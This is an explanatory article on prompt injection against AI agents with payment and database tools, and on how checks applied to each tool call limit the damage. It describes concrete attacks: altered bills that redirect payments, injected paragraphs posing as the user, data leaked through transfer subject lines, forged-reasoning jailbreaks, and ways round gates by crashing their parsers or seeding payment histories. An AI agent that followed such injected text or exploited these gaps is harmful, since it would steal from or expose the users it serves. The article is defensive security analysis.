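# Prompt injection against agents with payment and database tools: what a check on each tool call can stop

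## How an agent with payment and database tools can be hijacked

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes text that will reach a large language model, and the model follows it as though it came from the developer or the user. If the model only produces prose, the result is a bad answer. An AI agent is a model that can also use tools, which are functions that send a transfer, read a file or query a database. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the difference as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions. Such tools are now common. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. The repositories were for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting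 models to outside services.

One protection is to check every action before it runs. How much this can stop depends on what a hijacked agent proposes to do. That is easiest to follow in an example of a single small errand.

### The agent loop

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a simulated bank with eleven tools as part of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for agents. In one of the bank's sixteen user tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and gives only the name of the text file that holds it. The agent handles this in rounds:

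1. The runtime, which is the ordinary program around the model, assembles a context: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request.
2. From that context the model generates a tool call, a structured request to run one function with stated values. Here it is a call to read the file.
3. The runtime runs the function and appends the contents of the file to the context.
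4. The model generates its next output from the longer context. The bill gives an amount and an account number, so this time the call is a transfer with those two values.
5. The runtime makes the transfer and appends the bank's reply. The loop stops when the model produces an answer with no further call in it.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's context at step $t$ as $H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$, where $T_u$ is the user's task, $A_{1:t-1}$ is all earlier actions and $O_{1:t-1}$ is everything the tools have returned, called observations. The model samples the next action given that context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The user's request and the text of the bill are both parts of $H_t$, so anyone who can write into an observation can change the odds of what the agent does next without touching the model or the user's message.

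Now suppose an attacker has added a paragraph to the file that contains the bill. The paragraph is written to look like a message from the user and requests a separate transfer to another account. The agent has to read the file to do its job, and at step 4 the model may generate the attacker's transfer as well as the user's, or instead of it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) traces a run of this kind in which the agent opened the file and immediately proposed a payment to the attacker's account.

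### Why the model has no reliable way to tell

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types hostile text into the model's input. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in content that the agent will retrieve, such as the altered bill, and the victim is someone else who asked for something harmless.

The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in content that the model will process. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. The instructions could arrive through web pages that a search turns up, emails that an assistant processes, text that a user copies and pastes, or images. They compared letting a model process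 untrusted retrieved text with letting a computer execute arbitrary code. The products they attacked have changed many times since, but their diagnosis that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions has held up fairly well.

A model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Developers mark the parts with role tags (system, user, tool and so on) and train the model to give tool text less authority than user text. But the tags are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models of its day and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. *ASIDE* (2025) observes that an ordinary model gives a word the same internal vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. It rotates the vectors for data so that they differ from those for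 instructions from the start. This improved scores on a test of separation but does not guarantee that a model will keep the two apart.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a passage can outweigh its role tag in how a model represents it internally. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation placed entirely inside user tags. The classifier gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text.

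Style also affected behaviour. Forged reasoning in the model's own style got harmful requests through 61% of the time, compared with 10% for the same arguments in neutral wording. Models did resist crude attempts. In a test with a hostile web page, a fake user command on its own worked in 0–2% of runs on every model but one. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to that command, it worked in 56–70% of runs. The models' resistance therefore depended on the kind of text, which an attacker controls.

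People who know web security often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's values separately so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that language models cannot separate commands from data in this way, because they only predict the next token. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and calls the model "inherently confusable".

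### A deputy with valid credentials

That phrase alludes to an old problem in computer security, which Hardy described in the 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to keep them apart.

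A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is induced to use it by someone who has none. In the bill example, the agent is the deputy. It holds a valid credential for the user's account. The stranger has no credential, but the stranger's words reach the agent, and the agent's call reaches the bank. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The bank checks the credential and finds the right customer and a live session. This check is authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and it works as it should. The problem is in authorization, which Surapani and colleagues treat separately as the decision whether this particular action is allowed.

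*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for cases where the user lacks permission for a resource and the agent has it: $(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R$ while $(s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$, where $R$ is the set of permitted pairs. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everybody's salary. Testing the request against the employee's permissions instead of the agent's would stop this. The same test would not stop the transfer in the bill example, because the user is allowed to pay anyone, including the stranger. The user didn't intend that transfer, but a table of permissions doesn't record intentions.

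Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so that whoever names the file also supplies the permission. It is hard to see how to apply this to the bill, because the user would have to name the payee in the request, and finding out whom to pay is the work the user gave to the agent.

### The gate, and three kinds of injected request

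A model that cannot be relied on to ignore the stranger's paragraph may propose a transfer, but no money moves until the runtime executes the tool call. An action gate, or gate, is a check outside the model that allows the proposed call, blocks it or refers it to a person before it is executed. In the bill example, the gate acts once before the agent reads the file and again before the transfer. Yu and colleagues use fixed rules for the gate, while *StepGuard* (2026) uses a second model. When Yu and colleagues' gate blocks a call, the refusal goes back into the context as the tool's result and the agent carries on. Much of a gate's appeal is that it need not determine whether a sentence in a file was an instruction, though this does not settle what the gate can guarantee.

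Whether a gate can stop an injection depends on the call that the injection produces. Some calls are plainly forbidden. Suppose the stranger's paragraph gets the agent to change the account's password to one the stranger chose. If the bank's policy accepts new passwords only from the user's own messages, the gate can compare the proposed password with those messages and block the call, however the paragraph is worded.

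Other calls are unusual but permitted. For example, a policy might allow transfers to anyone the account has paid before, and an injected instruction might make the agent pay a former landlord. Nothing in the user's request explains the payment, but the check allows it because it satisfies the policy. A stricter rule, a spending limit or a question to the user might catch it, but would also interrupt legitimate work more often.

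The remaining possibility is a call that cannot be distinguished from one the user wanted. The stranger adds no paragraph to the bill and only replaces the account number. The agent makes the one payment the user asked for, with the right amount and stated purpose, but to the wrong account. He et al. call this a data-flow attack. Such an attack uses only the tools the task already needs and changes the values in the call. A control-flow attack needs an additional tool, as when a request to summarise emails ends in a transfer. Taking tools away from the agent does not stop a data-flow attack. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop this one either, because the false account number is data and a flawless model would copy it.

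This is the hard case because a gate works by comparing a call with a rule, the user's request or some record. The genuine bill and the altered one lead to calls that differ only in the account number, which the user never mentioned. With nothing to compare that number to, the gate can only let both payments through or stop both. The rules of Yu and colleagues stop both. Telling the payments apart takes a fact from outside the file, such as a verified record of the supplier's account or a confirmation from a user who actually checks the digits. In the extreme form of the problem, a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that a stranger can edit, so the stranger only has to add an item. This form is outside what He and colleagues promise for their defence.

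A policy-compliant injection is an injected request whose resulting call satisfies every rule of the gate. The payment to the landlord is one, and so is the altered bill under any rule that accepts account numbers from bills. Models may also be weakest against these injections. In 2024 tests, Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was conspicuously sensitive, such as emailing an authentication code. Those models are old, but if the pattern persists, requests that look like routine business are more likely to get past both the model and the gate.

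### How experiments keep score

Tests of agents often report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached, and benign utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Each rate is of little use without the other, since a check that blocked every tool call would cut the attack success rate for forbidden transfers to zero but also stop the agent from paying the user's bills. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the AgentDojo benchmark uses fixed functions to inspect the simulated world after each run, for instance to see whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created AgentDojo, did not use a language model as the judge because a good injection might hijack the judge too.

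The attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In a static attack, the attacker uses the same text against every defence, while in an adaptive attack he revises it to suit the defence he faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found rates near zero. He and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who fully knows the defence and the user's task and can see the agent's inputs and outputs, but they concede that such an attacker is unlikely in practice. Someone who sends out a thousand doctored bills has none of this knowledge or access. But adapting to a gate with fixed rules may take little skill, because the attacker needs to think of a request that the rules allow more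 than he needs to polish his wording.

### Charges and queries

A charge does its harm when it executes, and everything relevant (who gets paid, how much, and from which account) is in one call. A database query can also do immediate damage, by changing or deleting rows. If it returns data instead, the query may look innocent at the time but lead to a leak several steps later, when the agent puts the data into an email or an answer. Surapani and colleagues therefore include both reads and writes among the calls that need authorization.

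The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to show how an agent can be made to read the wrong records. A logged-in patient asked for another patient's history and got it. After the developers added an instruction limiting the assistant to the current patient, the same request failed, but an indirect injection in an uploaded web page succeeded. The tool used a parameterised query, the standard defence against SQL injection, but this did not help because the query was well formed and only the patient number was wrong. Quarkslab fixed the tool by comparing that number with the identity of the logged-in user. The demonstration used a home-made application and a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but the flaw was in the tool and would exist with any model. The fix works because each patient may see only one record. It would not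 block any reads for a clerk who may read every customer's row.

Payment tools can leak data too. In the run that Yu and colleagues trace, the attacker wanted information, and the proposed transfer carried the name of the user's music-streaming service in its subject line. In another of their cases, the amount was zero and the subject line held the user's scheduled transactions, so a spending cap would not have stopped the transfer. A database can also be the source of an injection as well as its target. If customers write the text of their own support tickets, an agent that queries the ticket table brings a stranger's words into its context by the same route as the bill.

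## What a check on each tool call can guarantee in principle

Formally, a gate is a function with three inputs: the name of the tool, the values in the proposed call and a record of the current state. It returns allow or block:

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{values}, \text{state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{block}\}$$

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use this form for an airline's booking agent, where the state is the airline's database. Yu and colleagues use as the state a store of facts that grows during the conversation, such as which payees appear in the account's history. The gate in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, also takes as input an estimate of the call's cost, the output of an injection detector and a "taint" mark, which shows that the session has touched untrusted content. A gate that refers some calls to a person also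 fits the definition, if a referral counts as a block that the person can lift.

The gate's three inputs do not include the text that the agent has read. If a clumsy injection and a skillful one lead to the same call in the same state, the gate makes the same decision. The attacker's wording affects only which calls the model proposes. This no longer holds if the gate uses a detector's output, because that output depends on the text.

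### Three conditions for a guarantee

The idea of a gate dates back to at least 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a small trusted component that stands between a program and the resources it requests and checks each access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out design principles for such mechanisms. One of them is complete mediation, which means that the mechanism checks every access. For an agent, a guarantee needs complete mediation and two further conditions.

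Complete mediation is easy to lose. Suppose the gate checks only the bank's transfer tool, but the agent also has a tool for sending web requests and can read the bank's access key from a file. A hijacked agent can then use the key to make a transfer by web request, which the gate doesn't check.

The gate must also be correct, because small mistakes in it can let harmful calls through. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four increasingly strict gates on 33 harmful variants of tool calls, which used tricks such as giving a list of recipients where the check expected one, or writing a number as text. A plain list of allowed tools let 27 through, simple checks on argument values let through 18, and a hardened version of those checks let through 6. The strictest gate, which tied permissions to the current task and restricted where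 confidential data could go, let through one. The simple and hardened checks performed equally well against attackers who did not vary the values. Against a simulated attacker with up to 25 attempts, the simple checks failed in 85% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31%. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small because ordinary use doesn't reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted path, so somebody has to find it by inspection.

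Finally, the check must not treat the model's own claims as facts. An attacker might inject a claim that the user has already approved a transfer, and the model might repeat it. The repeated claim has no effect in Yu and colleagues' gate, because only the fields of tool results and the user's own messages can add to the store of facts.

The check has to separate trusted from untrusted data within a single tool result, though. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second language model to check tool calls and instructs it to trust tool results over the user's claims. This helps when a user falsely claims to have a supervisor's permission. But the instruction does not distinguish structured fields from notes in the same tool result, which a stranger may have written. Structured fields can mislead too. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send the user an unsolicited payment and so appear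 in the transaction history as a known counterparty. Their tests did not include this attack.

### The theorem, and what it leaves out

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, state the guarantee as a theorem. Their gate has a finite list of action types $\mathcal{A}$ and a deterministic function $\sigma$ that returns allow or deny. The model proposes an action from the list, $\sigma$ decides, and a trusted adapter turns an allowed proposal into the real call. Suppose that $\sigma$ is deterministic, mediates every call and contains no language model. Then no sequence of model outputs can cause the execution of an action outside $\mathcal{A}$, or of an action $a$ for which

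$$\sigma(a, \text{params}, \text{ctx}) = \text{deny}.$$

Here params are the values in the call and ctx is the context, such as the user's identity and the labels on the data.

The proof is short: an action runs only if the adapter executes it, and the adapter executes only what $\sigma$ has allowed. The theorem roughly restates its conditions, but it gives a guarantee that no amount of training can match, because it holds for every sequence of model outputs. That includes outputs from a model the attacker controls completely and outputs caused by attacks nobody has thought of yet.

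In a simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues varied how readily a model obeys injected text, from very resistant to very susceptible. Across that range, the success rate of single attacks rose from 2% to 98% when the only defence was a cautionary prompt, and from 0.5% to about 8% behind their strictest gate. They also tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The larger one proposed the attacker's call in 84% of attacked episodes, and the gate admitted 7.7%. Those attacks were static and the models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the call ran.

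The gate still let some attacks through, which is consistent with the theorem because it covers only calls for which $\sigma$ returns deny. In the bill example, the forbidden password change is such a call. If the policy allows payments to past payees and to accounts named in bills, the theorem doesn't cover the payment to the former landlord or the bill with the altered account number. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the attacks that got past the strictest gate also used allowed calls, such as writing a false report when the agent had permission to write reports. They conclude that further checks on values cannot eliminate these attacks.

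Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge this limit. They claim only authorization security, meaning that no forbidden action runs, and not overall safety, meaning that no harm results. They also state that adversarial text cannot influence $\sigma$. The text cannot change the function, but an attacker can choose some of its inputs. An injection can set the values in the call, and a seeded transaction history sets part of the context. The function then correctly returns allow for a payment the user never wanted.

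A gate that denied every call would also satisfy the theorem, so Bhattarai and Vu propose two usability targets. The gate should wrongly block less than 5% of calls in ordinary work and reduce task success by less than 10%. No measurements support these targets yet.

How strong the guarantee sounds depends on the definition of a violation. For Bhattarai and Vu, a violation is an action that the deployed policy would deny, so a lax policy produces few violations. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) uses the user's permission as the standard instead:

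$$\text{Induced}(c_t, O_i) \not\Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid \mathcal{X}_{<t})$$

Even if an observation $O_i$ led the model to propose the call $c_t$, the user $U$ may not permit that call, given everything that came before. By this standard, paying the altered bill is a violation even if the policy allows it. A gate has no direct access to what the user permits, so its rules have to approximate it using the call and the state.

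### Four questions a policy can ask

Most rules for payments answer one of four questions. Each stops some injected payments and passes others:

| Question | An injected payment it stops | An injected payment it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this tool allowed? | A transfer during a request to summarise emails | A transfer of 5,000 dollars to the stranger while the agent is paying a bill |
| Are the values within limits? | The same 5,000-dollar transfer, under a cap of 200 dollars | A transfer of 150 dollars to the stranger |
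| Where did the values come from? | The 150-dollar transfer, if the stranger's account number appears only in the bill | A transfer to the former landlord, whose account is in the payment history |
| Did the user ask for this action? | The transfer to the landlord, which nothing in the request explains | Payment of the altered bill, which the user did ask the agent to pay |

Capability gating checks which tools an agent may call and ignores the values in the call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong version in which the agent fixes its list of calls before it reads any untrusted data. For example, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss. An injection in the calendar cannot add a call, but it can rewrite the body of the email. The altered bill is also a data-flow attack and would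 get through in the same way.

Another pattern from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues keeps the untrusted value away from the planning model. The model handles a variable that stands for the account number, and an ordinary program substitutes the number when the call runs. This protects the model from the text, but the money still goes to whatever account the variable holds. The paper's starting principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. Strictly applied, the principle would rule out paying a bill based on its contents.

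Limits on values are simple to write and compute, and they need no judgement about the source of a payment. That is also their weakness, because a cap of 200 dollars applies equally to the stranger and the electricity company. The cap also blocks the user's rent unless someone approves an exception.

Provenance rules check where a value came from. Yu and colleagues' banking rule accepts a recipient only if the user has named it or it appears in the transaction history. As the bill example showed, this rule refuses the genuine bill as well as the altered one. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* explains that a gate for open-ended work cannot refuse every value the agent finds by reading, because legitimate calls often need values that exist nowhere else. Systems that track each value's source in more detail can apply more precise rules, but somebody still has to decide which sources to trust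 for which values.

Checking whether the user requested an action comes closest to what matters, but it is the hardest check to compute. Yu and colleagues have a rule for this, though they acknowledge that their test is shallow. A payment counts as requested if the user named the recipient or the recipient is in the history. Any other change can count as requested if the user's messages contain a verb such as "update" or "pay". The rule shows that the user asked for some change, but not which one, so an unrequested payment to the landlord passes if the landlord is in the history. They think a better rule would tie each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they have not tested one.

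A gate can also require the user to approve a call. Yu and colleagues' gate requires a confirmation for each change to the airline's bookings. Each confirmation is valid for one attempt, so a retry after an error needs a new one. Otherwise the agent could alter the call before retrying it. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

A check that combines all four questions stops more attacks, but not all of them. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the landlord the amount in his latest email, and someone has changed that amount from 150 dollars to 190. The tool is allowed, the amount is below the cap, the payee is known and the user asked for the payment. If the policy accepts amounts from emails, the check will allow the altered payment.

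### Why rewording an attack does not help

Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, which makes filters on text hard to maintain. Yu and colleagues argue that a gate doesn't face this problem, and they make the argument precise. Let $P$ be the finite set of structural predicates, which are yes-or-no properties that the gate can evaluate from a call and its store of facts. "The recipient is unknown" is one. For an attack $x$, let $\pi(x) \subseteq P$ be the predicates that any call achieving the attack's goal must satisfy. Two attacks are structurally equivalent when

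$$\pi(x) = \pi(x').$$

The gate decides using only these predicates, so it treats equivalent attacks alike. The number of rules it needs grows with the number of classes, however many phrasings attackers invent.

AgentDojo's simulated bank has nine attack goals, which Yu and colleagues sort into three classes. Seven depend on who the recipient is, one on who supplied a new password, and one on whether the user asked for a change to a scheduled payment. One attacker may split a large sum into three transfers and another may hide data in the subject line of a zero-value transfer, but both must send a transfer to an unknown account, so the same rule stops both. Once a model has followed an injection, someone testing the gate therefore learns little more from a thousand wordings of the same request than from one, and would learn more from a tenth goal that needs a different kind of call.

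The argument has a gap where it matters most. Call $B$ the set of predicates that trigger a block. The gate stops an attack when $\pi(x)$ shares at least one member with $B$, and a policy-compliant injection is one where

$$\pi(x) \cap B = \emptyset.$$

Such an attack falls outside every class that the existing rules block, however many there are. To stop it without stopping legitimate work, a new rule would have to use a predicate that the attack satisfies and legitimate work doesn't. For a payment to a known payee, $P$ may contain no such predicate, and blocking the whole class would stop every payment to known payees, including rent.

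An injected payment that complies with the policy does not always profit the attacker. In a few of their own tests, Yu and colleagues saw the agent divert an injected payment to a payee already in the history, and the attacker received nothing. To profit, the attacker has to be a known payee, control one, or get into the history first. A recipient rule therefore limits theft to a much smaller group than everyone who can write text the agent reads. This is a real gain, though smaller than a benchmark's near-zero attack rate might suggest.

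### How much money is at risk

A calculation with made-up numbers shows which controls hold up when the attacker adapts. Suppose an operator's agents make $N = 10{,}000$ runs. A share $p = 1\%$ of the runs read poisoned content, and a share $h = 5\%$ of those end in a hijack with one bad payment each. That gives

$$N \cdot p \cdot h = 10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5$$

bad payments. At 2,000 dollars each, the operator loses 10,000 dollars with no gate.

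Now add a rule on recipients that passes one bad payment in ten, and a cap of 200 dollars per payment. If $q$ is the share of bad payments that the gate passes and $v$ is the amount of each, the expected loss is

$$E[L] = N \cdot p \cdot h \cdot q \cdot v = 5 \times 0.1 \times 200 = 100 \text{ dollars}.$$

This apparent hundredfold improvement assumes that the attacker knows about the cap but does not adapt to the rule on recipients. He asks for exactly 200 dollars, since the gate would block a request for 2,000. If he fits every request to the whole policy, $q$ rises from 0.1 to 1, all five payments pass, and the loss is 1,000 dollars.

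The rule on recipients gave a tenfold reduction in the first case and none in the second. Its pass rate of one in ten applies to a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can choose different ones. The attacker can also raise the hijack rate $h$ by writing better injections, and has some control over $p$ because he can plant more poisoned content. The cap, by contrast, limits every payment that runs, regardless of who wrote the request or how well they understood the policy. Even against the fully adapted attacker, it reduces the loss from 10,000 dollars to 1,000.

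That bound assumes that each hijacked run makes only one bad payment, which a per-call cap does not enforce. If each of the five hijacked agents repeats its 200-dollar transfer twenty times, the loss is 20,000 dollars, twice the loss with no gate in the original example. Similarly, in one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the user had only asked a question, but an injection led the agent to pay a known payee four instalments of 10,000 dollars, each of which satisfied the rules on its own.

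A check on each tool call can limit the total loss from repeated payments if it keeps a running total for each account and blocks any payment that would take that total above, say, 500 dollars a day. If an attacker hijacks agents on five different accounts, the loss is then at most 2,500 dollars a day, however often the agents repeat the transfer. The check must save the total between runs and prevent two agents working at once from both reading it before either has updated it. A limit per account still leaves the operator exposed to an attack on thousands of accounts at once, so the service also needs an overall limit. The user's genuine payments count toward the same limits, so an attacker can use up the allowance and leave a real bill unpaid.

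Database tools also need both a per-query limit and a daily limit. If a check allows at most 100 rows per query but sets no daily limit, a hijacked agent can copy a whole table 100 rows at a time.

Human approval has the same weakness under repetition. Suppose a reviewer misses one bad payment in ten, independently each time. An agent that submits twenty bad payments gets at least one approved with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Aljumaily and colleagues found this effect in simulation. When a human reviewer was the only gate, a fully compromised model nearly always got a severe action through, even if the reviewer never tired. They propose an approval budget, which automatically denies requests after a fixed number in one episode. With a budget of three, the probability in the example drops to about 27%. The reviewer's error rate is an assumption in both the example and the simulation,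 so the direction of these effects is more reliable than the percentages.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate is a program, so it can crash. When it does, the call still runs if the gate fails open, but not if it fails closed.

Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. When one of their gates raises an error, the system logs it and lets the call through, because they did not want bugs in the gates to block legitimate work. They had some reason to worry, since a check against the correct solutions showed that one gate had been wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks, though another had been right in all 161. Failing open is defensible for their aim, which was to stop an agent from breaking the airline's rules by mistake, because a crash is then an accident and rarely coincides with a forbidden booking.

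An attacker might cause the crash deliberately, for example by finding an oddly formatted account number that the bank accepts but that crashes the gate's parser. Every such payment then runs unchecked. In the calculation above, $q$ becomes 1 and the caps disappear too, because they were part of the gate that crashed. The theorem no longer applies either, since these calls execute without a decision to allow them.

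Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends the opposite, which is to refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. They reasoned that a mistake in such a system causes refusals that users quickly notice and report, whereas a mistake in a system that allows everything except what it excludes may go unnoticed. The drawback is that a malformed bill that would have got a payment past a gate that fails open can make a gate that fails closed refuse all payments until someone repairs it. For most payments a delay does less harm than a theft, because the user can still pay by hand, but time-critical invoices might be an exception.

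A gate can also fail open without crashing. Yu and colleagues use two kinds of rule, which handle missing facts differently. A precondition, such as "the user has confirmed", blocks the call until the gate has evidence that it holds. A prohibition, such as "the recipient is unknown", blocks the call only when the gate has evidence that it holds, so a missing fact lets the call through. In one case, their rule checked a value named "recipient", but the email tool named it "recipients", so the rule never blocked anything. They now check for such mismatches before they deploy a set of rules.

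Rules that mistakenly blocked too much were easier to spot than rules that allowed too much. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before any action, but also blocked the two tools that identify customers. No conversation could have got past that point, so a single test run would have exposed the mistake.

Operators can depend less on the choice if the bank or card issuer also enforces the daily limit of 500 dollars. A crash in the agent's gate then removes the rule on recipients, but losses are still limited to 500 dollars a day.

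## What audits of agent frameworks and payment protocols found

All these guarantees assume that somebody has put a gate between the model and its tools. Developers often build agents on a framework, a software library that runs the agent loop. If the framework has no gate, every developer who uses it has to notice this and add one.

### What three packages check by default

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) searched the public source code of three packages for gates, which are fixed rules that check the values in each proposed call before it takes effect and refuse the call if the check fails or crashes. Two of the packages, LangChain (audited together with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are general frameworks for building agents. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, connects an agent to Stripe, a payment processor. He recorded the exact version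 of the code he read so that others can check his findings.

None of the packages had such a rule by default. LangChain looks up the tool named in the model's output and runs it with the model's values. It usually checks the form of the values first, for example that an amount is a number, but a stranger's account number has the same form as a supplier's. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that LangChain runs at each step, but LangChain does not block a call based on what a callback returns. They can also add a step that asks a person for approval. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes the model's values straight to it.

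The Stripe toolkit has two controls. The developer lists the actions that the agent may take, and Stripe issues a restricted key that works only for certain kinds of operation. If both permit refunds, the agent can refund 20 dollars to a customer who returned a mug or 2,000 dollars to one who returned nothing, because neither control checks the amount or the recipient. Of the four things a policy can check, they cover only whether the tool is allowed. The toolkit passes on the amount, currency and customer as the model wrote them.

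To confirm his reading, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and gave it to LangChain, connected to a mock payment system. LangChain ran the call, and LlamaIndex did the same in a similar test. He did not inspect the remote service that Stripe runs for agents, which may make further checks. The audit dates from June 2026 and covers only the versions he read, so developers would need to repeat the check on the version they use.

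An audit like this can show that a check is missing but not how often the gap leads to a loss, which also depends on how many developers add their own checks, how often their agents read hostile text and how often the models follow the instructions in it. Mellafe Zuvic has figures only for the last of these. In a sandbox, 27 models received injections that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for large volumes of customer messages, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models.

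Separate tests compared this framing with a crude demand for the same action. The share of attempts rose from 3% with the crude demand to 46% with this framing for Mistral Large, and from 0% to 57% for Gemma 3 12B. This supports the suspicion that models are weakest against requests that look like routine business, though all the attacks came from one author's collection and each lasted a single turn.

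### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is a gate called ScopeGate. It contains no language model and checks each proposed call in a fixed order:

1. **Scope.** The gate denies any tool that the operator's policy does not list.
2. **Authorization.** For each argument that the policy restricts, the value must be on a list of approved values, such as verified payout accounts.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount of a payment or refund must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
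4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy demands it, the call must come with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice.
5. **Default deny.** Only a call that has passed every stage runs, and any error counts as a denial.

The authorization stage is the check that the audited packages lacked. It also handles mismatched names better. A mismatched name disabled one of Yu and colleagues' rules, but in Mellafe Zuvic's algorithm as written, the same error would block the payment, because a missing value is not on the approved list, and somebody would notice.

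The approved values must come from a source that the model cannot influence, even indirectly. If the model could propose additions to the list of payees, an injection that changed the payment could also change the list. In the bill example, the agent could not pay a new supplier until someone had verified and added the supplier's account.

In the tests, none of 48 hand-written attacks got past the gate. They included disguised spellings of account names, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. The same attacks had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which rejected an amount only if it was greater than the ceiling. The special value "not a number" is not greater than anything, so it passed. The current version accepts an amount only if it lies within the range, so it rejects "not a number".

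Mellafe Zuvic also let a model attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds and told the model the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a payment scenario, another model tried to redirect a payout in all ten runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. It allowed all ten legitimate calls.

The author tested his own tool, and the tests are easier than they look. The approved list in the payout scenario held one account, so a single comparison settled every case. A malicious payment to an account on the list would face only the ceiling and the idempotency check. The ceiling applies to each call, and the published algorithm keeps no running total. The idempotency check requires only that a key is present, so twenty payments with different keys, each under the ceiling, would all pass.

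Ten legitimate calls are also too few to estimate how often the gate wrongly blocks users. A gate that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below Bhattarai and Vu's target of 5% would take about 59 legitimate calls with none blocked.

### Who signs what in AP2

With ScopeGate, whoever runs the agent does the check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, assigns much of the checking to merchants and payment companies. It relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorized. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the record's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the signature came from that private key and that the record hasn't changed since.

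AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires two mandates for a purchase. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular cart, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that cart. Both contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's signed offer, so nobody can use a mandate for one cart to pay for another.

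AP2's *Flow Examples* give the steps for a user who is present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs an offer that fixes the contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model may operate.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the contents. The user approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the user's key signs both mandates.
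4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, verifies the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

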